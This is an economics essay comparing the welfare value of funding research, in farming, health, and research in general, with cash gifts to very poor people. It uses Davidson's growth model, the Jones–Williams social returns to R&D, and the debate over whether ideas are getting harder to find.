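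The best evidence comes from farming. Across more than 200 studies of CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, the median return was about $9.50 per dollar. Alston, Pardey and Rao also estimated how much extra food developing countries produced from 1960 to 2015 because their farm productivity rose above its 1961 level. They divided the value of that food by what CGIAR and the countries' governments spent on farm research, and got $13.70 per dollar. *Benefit–Cost Analysis of Increased Funding for Agricultural Research and Development*, by Rosegrant and colleagues, projects future returns of $29 to $35 per dollar, depending on the scenario, with a central figure of $33.

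These returns are worth much more than the same returns in a rich country, because a dollar is worth more to the people who gain. If they live on $2,000 a year, each dollar is worth 25 units to them, and a return of $13.70 comes to about 340 units. That is more than three times the value of a dollar of cash to someone living on $500. A return of $33 comes to 825 units, close to the bar.

Even so, some of the gains from cheaper food go to richer buyers. The figures for past research are averages over decades, including the years when new crop varieties spread fastest. The $33 depends on models of how far yields would rise. I trust the ranking of research above cash more than the exact numbers, since the return on research could fall to $4 before cash at $500 did as much good.

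The health figures are larger. Policy Cures, a research group, estimated that a set of medical advances against neglected diseases saved 598 million years of life between 2000 and 2024. All research on those diseases cost $97.9 billion between 1994 and 2022, including failures. If a year of life is valued at $20,000, the return is about $122 per dollar. The research cost about $164 for each year of life saved, and Coefficient Giving counts a healthy year as 100,000 units, so the return in its units is about 610 per dollar. The true return is lower because the $97.9 billion leaves out the cost of making the drugs and getting them to patients, though the same drugs will also keep saving lives after 2024.

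Clancy and Fry acknowledge that much of this research took place in rich countries, so it is better evidence for working on poor countries' diseases than for paying scientists who live there. To support paying those scientists, they cite a US National Institutes of Health programme that trains scientists from poorer countries in AIDS research. When graduates went home, their colleagues also became more productive, and the programme produced extra papers at around $10,000 each, compared with over $1 million per paper for the agency's average grant. But a paper is far from being a cure, and some papers matter far more than others.

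*Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund* (Kennedy and Klemin, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving's newest research fund, which has $135 million in initial commitments to test new uses for off-patent medicines, with a focus on poorer countries. A company that paid for such a trial would earn little from it, because doctors could prescribe any rival's cheap version. Tranexamic acid dates from the early 1960s, and its inventors hoped it would treat severe bleeding after childbirth, but the World Health Organization did not recommend it for that until 2017, after a large trial. Such bleeding kills almost 45,000 women a year, and the drug cuts deaths from it by nearly a third when given soon after delivery.

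A trial like that can easily clear the bar. A $30 million trial would have to add 300,000 years of healthy life, or save about 6,000 women's lives at 50 years each. Kennedy thinks that recommending tranexamic acid even five years earlier might have saved tens of thousands of lives. Most trials will not find a treatment as valuable as tranexamic acid, but if only one in five succeeded, each success would need to save 30,000 lives, which is within the range he suggests.

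Other funders' choices also affect how much the next dollar can achieve. In 2022 the US government provided $1.918 billion for research on neglected diseases, more than 76% of the world's investment. It has since cut or paused some support for research in developing countries, including a network of 21 American laboratories that work with universities abroad on farming. If good projects lost their money along with weak ones, a donor who steps in now may achieve more per dollar than historical averages suggest.

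## When a research dollar falls below a consumption dollar

How much good a research dollar does depends on how far it raises productivity at first and on how long that gain lasts. Economists get both from one equation:

growth = constant × L^λ × A^(φ−1)

Growth is the yearly growth of productivity, L is research effort, and A is the current level of productivity. The constant only sets the scale. Davidson takes the equation from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and Jones and Summers also use it, with different letters.

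The crowding parameter, λ, determines how much extra research effort raises growth within a year. At Davidson's value of 0.75, doubling effort multiplies that year's growth by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Growth less than doubles because some teams duplicate each other's work, and new recruits may be less able than existing researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially as research has expanded.

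Idea difficulty, φ, determines how past progress affects growth. If φ is 1, the exponent φ − 1 is zero and A drops out, so the same effort produces the same percentage growth forever. At any lower value, each advance slows the next one. Davidson uses −1.4, which makes the exponent −2.4, so a 10% rise in productivity cuts growth by about a fifth unless research effort rises too. Keeping productivity growth at 1% a year requires effort to grow by 2.4 / 0.75, or 3.2% a year. This is close to the historical record Davidson fits, in which effort recently grew by about 3% a year and productivity by about 1%.

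### The gap opens, then shrinks

Suppose research effort rises by a small fraction v for a single year. A small percentage rise in L raises L^λ by λ times that percentage, and growth rises with it. The productivity gap at the end of the year is therefore

initial gap = λ × g × v

where g is growth without the extra research. If the world spent 1% more on research for one year, the gap would be 0.75 × 1% × 1%, or 0.0075%.

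From the second year on, a world that got the extra research does the same amount of research as one that did not, so L is the same in both and only A differs. The world that got the extra research starts the second year 0.0075% more productive, which lowers its A^−2.4 by 2.4 times as much, or 0.018%. Its productivity therefore grows by 0.99982% that year instead of 1%, and its lead shrinks by 0.00018 percentage points, which is 2.4% of the lead.

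The same steps work for any values, and give

yearly shrinkage of the gap = (1 − φ) × g

The lead shrinks because the extra researchers used up some of the easier ideas. In this equation, if yearly effort stays constant, productivity depends on the total amount of research ever done. Adding one year of research to a total of 100 years raises the total by 1%. When the total reaches 200 years, the extra year is only 0.5% of it, and the lead has halved.

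If research effort stays constant, each halving also takes twice as long as the one before, because the total has to double each time. In a rough version of his calculation, Davidson has the first take 15 years, the next 30 and the one after that 60. Constant effort would be a change from the past. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Charles Jones attributes part of American growth over the past fifty years to rising research intensity, the share of resources that goes to research, and warns that growth could slow markedly.

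The gap in this equation is a percentage. If φ is above zero, the gain in dollars keeps growing even as the percentage falls, because incomes grow faster than the gap shrinks. Under logarithmic utility, the welfare gain depends on the percentage.

### Fourteen cents a year

The world spends about 2.3% of its output on research, so one more dollar raises research spending by a fraction 1 / (0.023 × world output). Multiplying that fraction by λ and by growth gives the proportional rise in productivity. Multiplying this by world output gives the gain in dollars, and world output cancels out.

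With Davidson's multipliers for credit (0.4), spread (0.7) and capital (1.5), the first-year yield of a research dollar is

0.75 × 1% × 0.4 × 0.7 × 1.5 / 2.3% = 0.137

So a dollar of research raises total world income by 13.7 cents in its first year. Everyone's income rises by the same percentage, so under logarithmic utility the welfare gain equals that of giving that amount to someone with the world average income of $10,000. I'll call a dollar given to someone at that income an average-income dollar.

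With population constant, the percentage gain is worth 0.137 average-income dollars in every later year too, reduced if the gap has shrunk or later welfare is discounted. The total is 0.137 multiplied by the *discounted years* of benefit, a sum in which each year is weighted by those reductions.

A dollar to someone on $500 is worth 20 average-income dollars. The research dollar falls below the cash dollar when

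0.137 × discounted years < 10,000 / recipient's income

The condition can also be read as the number of years that research needs:

| Recipient's yearly income | Worth of a dollar, in average-income dollars | Discounted years research needs to tie |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 7.3 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 73 |
| $500 | 20 | 146 |
| $200 | 50 | 365 |

A dollar of research needs only eighteen months of undiminished benefit to match a dollar of cash given to someone in a rich country. Matching a dollar given to someone very poor takes a century and a half or more, so the discount rate and how fast the gap shrinks determine the result.

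### Two paths and two discount rates

On the path where the gap halves after 15 years, then after another 30, then another 60 and so on, each stage is worth 15 full years. The first 15 years count in full, the next 30 count half, and the next 60 count a quarter. Without discounting, research would therefore eventually beat any cash gift, but it would take about 13,000 years to catch up with cash at $500.

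Pure time preference (δ) makes those distant stages nearly worthless. At Davidson's 0.2% a year, the first five stages add 14.8, 14.1, 12.9, 10.8 and 7.6 years, and all later stages add about 5, for a total of 65. At 1.5% a year, where welfare a century away counts for less than a quarter as much as welfare today, the total is 30.

If the gap never shrank, the total would be 1 / δ, which is 500 years when δ is 0.2% and 67 years when it is 1.5%. The four results below come from multiplying 0.137 by these totals, assuming logarithmic utility and a constant population, and are not Davidson's own.

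| What happens to the gap | δ | Discounted years | Worth of a research dollar, in average-income dollars | Break-even income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves after 15, 30, 60… years | 0.2% | 65 | 8.9 | $1,100 |
| Halves after 15, 30, 60… years | 1.5% | 30 | 4.1 | $2,500 |
| Never shrinks | 0.2% | 500 | 68 | $150 |
| Never shrinks | 1.5% | 67 | 9.1 | $1,100 |

Research beats cash to people on $500 a year in one case out of four, the one with a gap that never shrinks (φ = 1) and a very low discount rate. In that case it also beats cash to people on $200 a year, by 68 to 50. With a permanent gap and a 1.5% discount rate, research does about as well as it does with a shrinking gap and a 0.2% discount rate. So someone who rejects Davidson's view of idea difficulty but discounts future welfare more heavily can still reach his conclusion.

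In every case, research does more good than cash given to anyone living on more than $2,500 a year, so these cases don't support giving the money to people near the world average, let alone people in rich countries.

### Is the staircase too crude?

The 15-year figure does not quite match the inputs behind the 0.137 figure. Davidson's rough calculation uses λ = 1, φ of about −2, and economic growth of 30% over 15 years, or nearly 2% a year. The 0.137 figure is based on 1% productivity growth. With 1% growth, φ = −1.4 and constant research effort, the first halving would take about 42 years.

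The table also assumes the gap falls in steps, when it would really fall smoothly. The steps keep the gap at its full size until the fifteenth year, which overstates the value of research. Correcting only the steps lowers the first row from 8.9 to 6.3. Using 42 years as well raises it to 12.3, which is still well below 20 and gives a break-even income of about $800.

The two errors roughly cancel, judging by Davidson's full simulation, which also lets research effort rise. The simulation's result is 21 average-income dollars. Dividing that by the yield before the adjustments for credit, spread and capital (0.75 × 1% / 2.3% = 0.326) gives 64 discounted years, close to the 65 in the table.

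A simpler version of the condition assumes that research effort keeps growing fast enough to hold productivity growth at 1%. The gap then shrinks by a constant 2.4% a year, and a research dollar is worth

0.137 / (δ + (1 − φ) × g)

At δ = 0.2%, a research dollar is worth 0.137 / 0.026, or 5.3 average-income dollars. To beat cash given to someone with an income of $500, it must be worth more than 20, so the discount rate and the shrinkage must total less than 0.137 / 20, or 0.68% a year. With shrinkage of 2.4%, research falls short even if future welfare is not discounted.

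Changing φ alone matters a lot. If λ stayed at 0.75 and the discount rate at 0.2%, a φ of just over 0.5 would be enough for a research dollar to match a consumption dollar. But to fit the historical record, a higher φ has to come with a lower λ.

If λ is 0.4, the low end of what Davidson finds plausible, fitting the same history requires a φ of about −0.3. The first-year yield falls from 13.7 cents to 7.3 cents, but the gap shrinks by only 1.3% a year. A research dollar is then worth 4.9 average-income dollars, down from 5.3. With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, the other pair that Davidson considers, it is worth 5.5. At a low discount rate, the assumed amount of crowding therefore changes the answer much less than it first appears to, as long as research effort keeps growing as it has. At δ = 1.5%, the assumption matters more, and λ = 0.4 gives 2.6 instead of 3.5.

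Doubling the share of growth credited to research doubles the value of a research dollar. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), a dollar given to someone living on $500 is worth 20 average-income dollars. If η were 2, it would be worth 400, and the gains from research would also count for less as people grew richer.

### The planner's rule

A government deciding on its own research budget needs a different benchmark, because its alternative to research is usually other investment or lower taxes. To find one, economists imagine a *social planner* who allocates the whole country's resources for everyone's benefit. The planner should add to research until the last dollar earns the same return as a dollar of other investment, because past that point other investment, such as building factories, would return more.

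Charles Jones and John Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, turned this rule into an estimate of how much research a country should do. They imagine that society consumes a dollar less this year and spends it on research. Next year it cuts research by just enough to bring knowledge back to its old path. Society produces more because it had the new ideas a year early, and it can also consume the money it saves on research. The social rate of return is the yearly gain from this exchange.

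The main part of that return is λ × g / s, where s is the share of output spent on research. This is the same expression as the first-year yield before Davidson adjusts for spread and capital. With his inputs, it comes to 0.75 × 0.4% / 2.3%, or 13% a year.

φ has no effect on the planner's return once growth is steady. If new ideas make later research harder, that lowers the return, but it also raises it, because an idea found today would be more expensive to find next year. Jones and Williams show that the two effects cancel exactly. All that remains is a small bonus of (1 − λ) times the growth of output, because crowding makes new ideas more expensive as research expands. Studies that estimate returns from productivity data leave out all of these effects, so they slightly understate the social return.

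The donor's calculation depends on φ because a donor cannot make other researchers do less next year. They continue to do as much as before, but on slightly harder problems, so the effect of the donor's contribution fades.

The return falls as spending rises, since s is in the denominator. A country that spends a larger share of output on research ends up more productive, but in this model its long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows and not on how large it is. So a country that doubles the share roughly halves the return. Setting the return equal to the real interest rate r gives

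optimal spending / actual spending = measured return / (r − (1 − λ) × growth of output)

Jones and Williams take 30% as the measured return, near the low end of the studies they review, and 7% as the interest rate, the average real return on American shares over a century. Without the small bonus, the ratio is 30 / 7, or 4.3, and they conclude that the best level of research spending is more than four times the actual one. With λ at 0.5 and output growing by 3% a year, the best level would be about 5.5 times actual spending. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998), the journal version, gives a more cautious "at least two to four times".

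The result covers applied research by companies, not basic science, and it depends on the 30% return being accurate. With Davidson's 13%, optimal research spending would still be about 1.9 times actual spending, even though those inputs make a research dollar do much less good than a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year.

A 30% return would also change the donor's comparison. After the adjustments for spread and capital, the first-year yield would be 0.315 instead of 0.137, and the first row of the four-case table would rise to 20.5, matching cash at $500. I don't think this settles the question in favor of research. Davidson finds it plausible that such studies overstate the return, because other causes of growth, such as spending on equipment, may rise along with research and be mistaken for its effect.

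### Could firms be doing too much research?

Patent races and the chance to take a rival's profits with a slightly better product both push companies to spend more on research than the planner would. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jones and Williams (1999) modeled a market economy with both these forces and the usual reasons for too little research, then removed each distortion in turn to see how much it mattered.

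Inventors capture only part of what their inventions are worth to buyers, and this had the largest effect on research spending. If they captured all of it, spending would rise by 140%. Letting them capture the benefit to later researchers would raise it by 16% to 36%. Making firms take account of the profits they take from rivals would cut spending by 24%, and making them take account of crowding would cut it by the fraction 1 − λ.

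| Crowding (λ) | Best research spending, as a multiple of the market's |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.55 |

These figures use a 7% interest rate. Firms overinvest only when crowding is extreme and interest rates are high, and at λ = 0.75 the optimal amount of research is a little over twice what firms do. The multiples are smaller than four partly because the model's firms already spend 6.6% of output on research. American industry spent about 2.2% in the period Jones and Williams used, so the gap between real spending and the model's optimum is considerably larger than in the table.

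Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, adds a cost that these calculations leave out. When a small firm cuts its costs, it expands partly by hiring workers away from its rivals. If the rivals charge a higher markup (the ratio of price to cost), buyers valued the workers' output more at their old firms, and society loses part of the gain from the lower costs. Among American public companies in 2015, Okumura found that over 90% of research spending by firms with less than 5% of their market returned less than it cost society, ignoring technology spillovers.

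Including spillovers reverses the result. When Okumura counts them, the social return exceeds the social cost for 99.7% of the research done by the patenting firms that generate them, and averages 6.24 times the private return. An older accounting method gives a ratio of 2.62 in the same economy. The difference comes mainly from Okumura's lower estimate of what firms earn, so it isn't evidence that research does more than twice as much good as economists thought. But it makes the case for subsidising small innovators depend heavily on how well economists have measured spillovers.

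### The same rule with cash as the benchmark

The planner can also compare research with someone's consumption instead of other investment. On a path of steady growth, the value of a research dollar is inversely proportional to research's share of output. In the case with a shrinking gap and δ at 1.5%, a research dollar is worth 4.1 average-income dollars, so the world could spend about four times as much on research, or 9% of output, before another research dollar did no more good than a dollar spent by someone with an income of $10,000. At δ = 0.2%, the figure is about 20% of output. No country has tried spending anything like this much on research, and the equation may not hold so far from experience.

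The last dollar spent on research already does less good than a dollar of cash given to someone living on $500 a year. At δ = 0.2%, research spending would have to fall from 2.3% of output to about 1% before the two did equal good. But a planner would fund the cash from richer people's consumption long before cutting research. A dollar spent by someone on $50,000 a year is worth 0.2 average-income dollars, while a research dollar is worth between 4 and 9 on the same assumptions.

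## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Research does less good than giving cash to the very poor mainly because its benefit fades, and in the growth equation it fades because each advance makes the next one harder. Davidson took the speed of that process from one study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that it takes more and more research to keep something improving by the same percentage every year. Other economists have since counted patents and concluded that firms find ideas at least as easily as they did forty years ago. If so, the benefit of a research dollar may last much longer than Davidson assumed.

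### Twenty-three times the research

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure *research productivity* by dividing yearly growth by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers once raised a crop's yield by 2% a year and it now takes 200, research productivity has halved. An "idea" is then whatever raises output by a fixed percentage, which is not how most people would count discoveries. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But their definition suits a comparison with cash, because under logarithmic utility welfare also depends on percentage gains.

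To count researchers across the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues start with spending on R&D, software, books, music and films, which official statistics group together. They divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, so it includes spending on laboratory equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers on lower pay. However, far more people now go to college. If the average graduate is less able than before, average earnings have risen more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability, and the measure would overstate the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by GDP per person instead.

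Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth fell by a little under half over the same period. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, and nearly all of that comes from the rise in effort. The fall slowed toward the end of the period. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, and from the 1980s to the 2000s it fell by a factor of 1.7, or less than 3% a year.

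A national average could mislead if the economy keeps adding products, because the extra researchers might be spread over more of them. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single products. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip density has grown by a steady 35% a year since 1971, while research effort by the firms that make chips and chip-making equipment has grown 18-fold.

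The factor depends on which research is counted. A company like Samsung does many kinds of research, so in one version Bloom and colleagues counted only a fraction of it, equal to the fraction of the company's patents that were for semiconductors. This and similar choices gave factors from 8 to 26. They found the same pattern in farming, where yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009 while research on them rose by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop.

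Moore's Law is a mild example of ideas getting harder to find, though. The 18-fold rise in research effort looks dramatic because chip density doubled so often, about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. In the economy as a whole, each time productivity has doubled, keeping growth steady has taken about nine times as many researchers.

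### Crowding or difficulty

Crowding (a low λ) and harder ideas (a low φ) could each explain why growth did not rise with research effort. In the growth equation, rising effort pushes the growth rate up by λ times the growth of effort. Past progress pulls it down by (1 − φ) times the growth of productivity. Since the 1930s effort has grown by 4.3% a year, and the growth rate itself has slipped by about 0.8% of its value each year. Productivity grew by roughly 1.65% a year, the rate that fits the values Bloom and colleagues published. So

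λ × 4.3% − (1 − φ) × 1.65% = −0.8%

This is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of λ and φ fit the history equally well. For example, φ is −2.1 if λ is 1 and −1.4 if λ is 0.75.

Separating the effect of research effort from the effect of past discoveries would take a period in which effort jumped while the stock of discoveries barely changed. The United States has had few such periods since 1930, because research effort and productivity have both risen fairly smoothly. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys ways to fit this equation, which includes both effects. The estimates tend to be very uncertain, since the data series are short and the inputs move together with the outputs.

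Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 in their main results. They argue that their measure of effort already gives less weight to less talented researchers, and that a lower λ would make the fall in research productivity smaller but not remove it. This choice is reasonable for testing whether research productivity is falling at all. Davidson needs to know what one more dollar does, and he prefers λ = 0.75, partly because some research steps must wait for others to finish.

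The choice affects the timing of the benefits more than their size. The table shows what happens if the world spends 1% more on research for one year, assuming research effort otherwise grows fast enough to keep productivity growing at 1%.

| | λ = 1, φ = −2.1 | λ = 0.75, φ = −1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gap at the start | 0.0100% | 0.0075% |
| Yearly shrinkage of the gap | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Gap after 41 years | 0.0028% | 0.0028% |
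| Gap after 100 years | 0.0005% | 0.0007% |
| Worth of a research dollar at δ = 0.2%, in average-income dollars | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Worth of a research dollar at δ = 1.5%, in average-income dollars | 4.0 | 3.5 |

With less crowding, the extra research achieves a third more at first, but the gap it creates shrinks faster. After about 41 years the gaps are equal for the two pairs, and after that the gap is larger with more crowding. The totals are close because the starting gap and the speed at which it shrinks are both proportional to λ, so λ would cancel out without discounting. Discounting favours the pair with less crowding because more of its benefit comes early. The break-even income at δ = 0.2% is about $1,800 with one pair and $1,900 with the other.

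This reassurance depends on λ being the same for a donor as it was for the economy since 1930. It may not be, because Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and shortages of talent to be worse when research doubles in a single year than when it grows gradually. Suppose λ is 1 over decades, so that φ is −2.1, but only 0.4 for a grant that arrives suddenly. The effect of the research dollar then both starts small and fades quickly. The dollar is worth about 2.2 average-income dollars, and the break-even income rises to about $4,500. A donor who commits money years ahead, so that laboratories have time to train people, could probably avoid some of this loss.

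### Have research institutions decayed?

Some people in Progress Studies, including the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, have suggested a third explanation. Perhaps ideas are as easy to find as ever, but the institutions that fund and organise research have become worse at finding them.

If ideas were no harder to find and worse institutions explained the whole fall in research productivity, institutions would have to be 41 times less efficient than in the 1930s. Today's researchers would then raise productivity by about 40% a year if they had 1930s institutions, which Davidson finds very implausible.

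The reply is strong against the literal claim, but its 40% figure assumes no crowding. If λ is 0.75, a 23-fold rise in researchers is only a 10-fold rise in effective effort, and growth under 1930s institutions would be about 19% a year. If λ is 0.4, growth would be about 6%. No leading economy has sustained 6% productivity growth for long, but that rate is easier to believe than 40%.

Davidson accepts that institutions may have become somewhat worse, in which case Bloom's data overstate how fast ideas get harder to find. A research dollar would then be worth more than Davidson calculated. If λ is 0.75 and worse institutions account for half of the yearly fall in research productivity, φ is about −0.2 instead of −1.4. The gap then shrinks by 1.2% a year, and a research dollar is worth 9.8 average-income dollars. The break-even income falls from about $1,900 to about $1,000.

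For research to match cash at $500 a year, institutions would have to account for about four-fifths of the fall, which would make them roughly a tenth as efficient as they were in the 1930s. Slower grant decisions and heavier paperwork could plausibly waste half of a scientist's time, but a loss of nine-tenths is much harder to believe. The decline is also steep where public institutions matter less. Intel and its rivals don't need grants to design chips, yet they needed many times more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

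Even if institutions had decayed that far, research done today would still depend on them. The low first-year yield of 13.7 cents is calculated from recent growth and spending, so it already includes any current waste. Decay changes the calculation by making the gain last longer. It also strengthens the case for spending on reform, because a repaired institution would raise the yield of every dollar spent through it.

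### More patents for each dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which measures ideas separately from growth. They point out that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from productivity growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. If farmers stopped buying better seeds, for example, yields would stagnate even if seeds kept improving.

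Fort and colleagues linked US patents to Census records on private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. They then studied how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to firm growth.

On the first step, they found that firms now get about 1.5 times as many patents for each inflation-adjusted research dollar as they did in the late 1970s. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% tended to get about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in the 2010s.

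Part of the disagreement with earlier work comes from which firms economists study. Among publicly traded companies, which Bloom and colleagues used for their firm-level results, patents per research dollar ended lower than they began. But these companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%, as smaller firms and firms outside manufacturing gained share.

More patents would mean little if they had become trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both measures rose relative to research spending, but breakthroughs surged around the computer and internet boom, then fell back and ended only somewhat above where they started. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, based on a 2025 draft of the study, reported that breakthroughs per research dollar had tripled, but the 2026 version does not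 support relying on that figure.

Fort and colleagues then checked whether firms now produce fewer patents than their research spending would predict. They tested this in 18 ways and found a clear long-run decline in only two, but one of those is the most direct test, which compares the simple count of patents with R&D spending.

The second step, the link from patents to growth, has held steady or strengthened. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. From 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points.

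The fall has been in the growth that patents do not explain. The table divides the sales growth of patenting firms into the parts associated with patents, with changes in employment, and with everything else.

| Period | Total sales growth | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| 2002–2007 | 10% | 3% | −1% | 8% |
| 2007–2012 | −6% | 2% | −5% | −3% |
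| 2012–2017 | 6% | 2% | 5% | −1% |
| 1977–2017 | 70% | 19% | 26% | 25% |

Patents account for 19 (43%) of the 44 points of growth that did not come from hiring. That is close to the 40% of productivity growth that Davidson credits to research, though the match is partly luck. The figure from Fort and colleagues is a correlation, and it leaves out the effect of one firm's ideas on other firms.

### Why both studies can be right

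Fort and colleagues and Bloom and colleagues mean different things by "idea", so their findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose an industry has 1,000 patents and a fixed research budget adds 20 a year, or 2%. Later it has 2,000 patents, and the same budget adds 30. Researchers now find 50% more patents per dollar, but the stock grows by only 1.5% a year. Ideas have become easier to find measured by patents per dollar, but harder to find measured by the percentage added to the stock, which is the measure that matters for percentage growth.

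Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research spending predicts more new patents but does not guarantee that the stock of patents grows at a faster rate. They find that the growth rate of the national patent stock rose over the period, which is unexpected on Bloom's account. But research spending roughly tripled over the same period, so the rising growth rate does not show that a fixed budget could have kept growth steady.

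Patents also leave out many ideas. Firms keep some as trade secrets, and a theorem or a better way to run a warehouse may never be patented. Fort and colleagues warn that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. So their evidence gives good reason to doubt that φ is as low as −1.4, but only weak reason to think it is close to 1.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a similar view in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. Without relying on patents, they used Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to measure how much a firm's research raises its output, and found that this return had risen sharply. They attribute the lack of faster growth to *obsolescence*, the loss of value when a rival brings out something better. Rivals' research has also become more effective, so each innovation earns money for a shorter time.

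### If the obstacle lies between the idea and the market

If Fort and colleagues are right that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back, whether the next research dollar is worth more or less depends on how that obstacle changes the effect of one more idea.

Some obstacles slow the whole economy without reducing the value of an idea. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, lists slower growth in the number of workers, which has meant fewer new firms. If such obstacles would have slowed growth anyway, an extra invention still adds as much as before. Bloom's method would wrongly count the slowdown as ideas getting harder to find, so the true φ would be higher than −1.4 and research would be worth more than Davidson calculated. If these obstacles caused half of the apparent fall in research productivity, the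 result would be 9.8 average-income dollars and a break-even income of about $1,000, the same as if institutions caused half.

Other obstacles reduce what each idea is worth. The Economic Innovation Group cites work by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who argue that ideas now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Such a change would barely show in a firm's own results. Jones and Summers cite a private return of 21% and a social return of 55%. If spillovers halved, the social return would fall by almost a third, to 38%, while the firm that paid for the research still earned its 21%. Fort and colleagues could therefore find a steady link between a firm's patents and its own growth whether or not spillovers had fallen. They suspect that falling spillovers are part of the explanation, but they have not measured them. If ideas still reach other firms but take longer to do so, the loss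 is small at a low discount rate.

Obsolescence matters less to a donor than to a firm, because customers keep the gain from an old product when a better one builds on it. A donor who funds research that anyone can use also avoids most of the spending that only wins customers from rivals.

Some of the missing growth may be happening in places economists aren't measuring. Fort and colleagues count sales only by firms' American sites, but many American companies now design products at home and make them abroad. For someone who cares equally about people everywhere, an American idea that raises output in a foreign factory is just as valuable even if that output doesn't appear in American statistics.

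On balance, obstacles between idea and market make research worth less than it would be in a better-run economy, but probably not less than Davidson estimated. He based his first-year yield on growth in recent decades, when those obstacles already existed. The evidence on patents is mostly about how fast the gain from research fades, and on that question it favours research. But the correction would have to be very large for research to match cash given to the poorest recipients. Research ties with cash at $500 only if ideas becoming harder to find explains no more than about a fifth of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

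Removing an obstacle could do far more good per dollar than funding research. If every idea added 1% more to growth for one year, the effect would equal raising world research spending by about 1.3%, or $27 billion. If research spending is worth 45 units per dollar, a campaign that achieved this could cost up to about $1.2 billion and still meet Coefficient Giving's bar of 1,000 units per dollar.

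A donor can already find a laboratory to fund, but it is harder to know what to campaign for, because nobody has yet identified a reform that would reliably speed the spread of ideas. The Asterisk essay blames markets that no longer reward the most productive firms, and suggests market power, regulation and poor investment decisions as possible causes without choosing between them. Goldschlag and the economist Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone could not explain why American business has become less dynamic.

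## What an extra research dollar yields when it is measured

Davidson's figure of 13.7 cents a year for each research dollar comes from growth statistics and a judgement about how much growth to credit to research. Economists have also tried to measure the return directly by tracking what happened after research spending changed. Most of their estimates are several times higher than his.

### Following a single programme

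The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms, and some states add their own money to those grants. Two firms with the same federal award can therefore have different budgets for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, so comparing them can come close to a controlled experiment. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan used those differences to estimate how many extra patents the money produced.

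*Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence by Innovation Growth Lab, describes how the researchers traced the spillovers. They matched the wording of the department's funding announcements to the technical classes of later patents, so they could count patents by firms that never had a grant. For each patent from a grant recipient, other inventors produced about three more. Recipients captured only 25% to 50% of the value, measured in patents. Tracing spillovers through patent citations would have missed about half of them.

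Other case studies measure the gain to the recipient. Sabrina Howell compared energy firms that narrowly won one of these grants with firms that narrowly missed, and found that winning roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. This is useful evidence about the next dollar, since a slightly larger budget would fund firms near the cut-off.

Patents and venture capital are not income, though, and a result for one programme may not hold for another. A narrow study can also miss gains elsewhere. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that NASA's Moon-landing contracts raised manufacturing output and jobs in the places that received them, but they found no lasting local gain in productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that this method cannot detect spillovers to the rest of the country, or from universities and NASA's own laboratories.

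### Comparing thousands of firms

The private return of 21% and social return of 55% that Jones and Summers cite come from a 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen. They compared the fields in which American firms held patents to measure how similar the firms' technology was, then estimated how much a firm's output rises when firms with similar technology do more research.

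Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) later asked whether spillovers had declined in this century. They estimated the social return at 57.7% and the private return at 13.6%. The social return had changed little, which is evidence against the view that growth has slowed because ideas now spread less between firms.

Arnaud Dyèvre (2024) applied a similar approach to government research. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* illustrates the method with a solar-panel maker. Energy research should help that firm more than medical research, and most in years when the Department of Energy is working on solar panels. Dyèvre used patents to measure how closely agencies' research overlapped with firms' work, in about 7,000 observations. When government research relevant to a firm rose by 1%, the firm's productivity rose by about 0.024% five years later.

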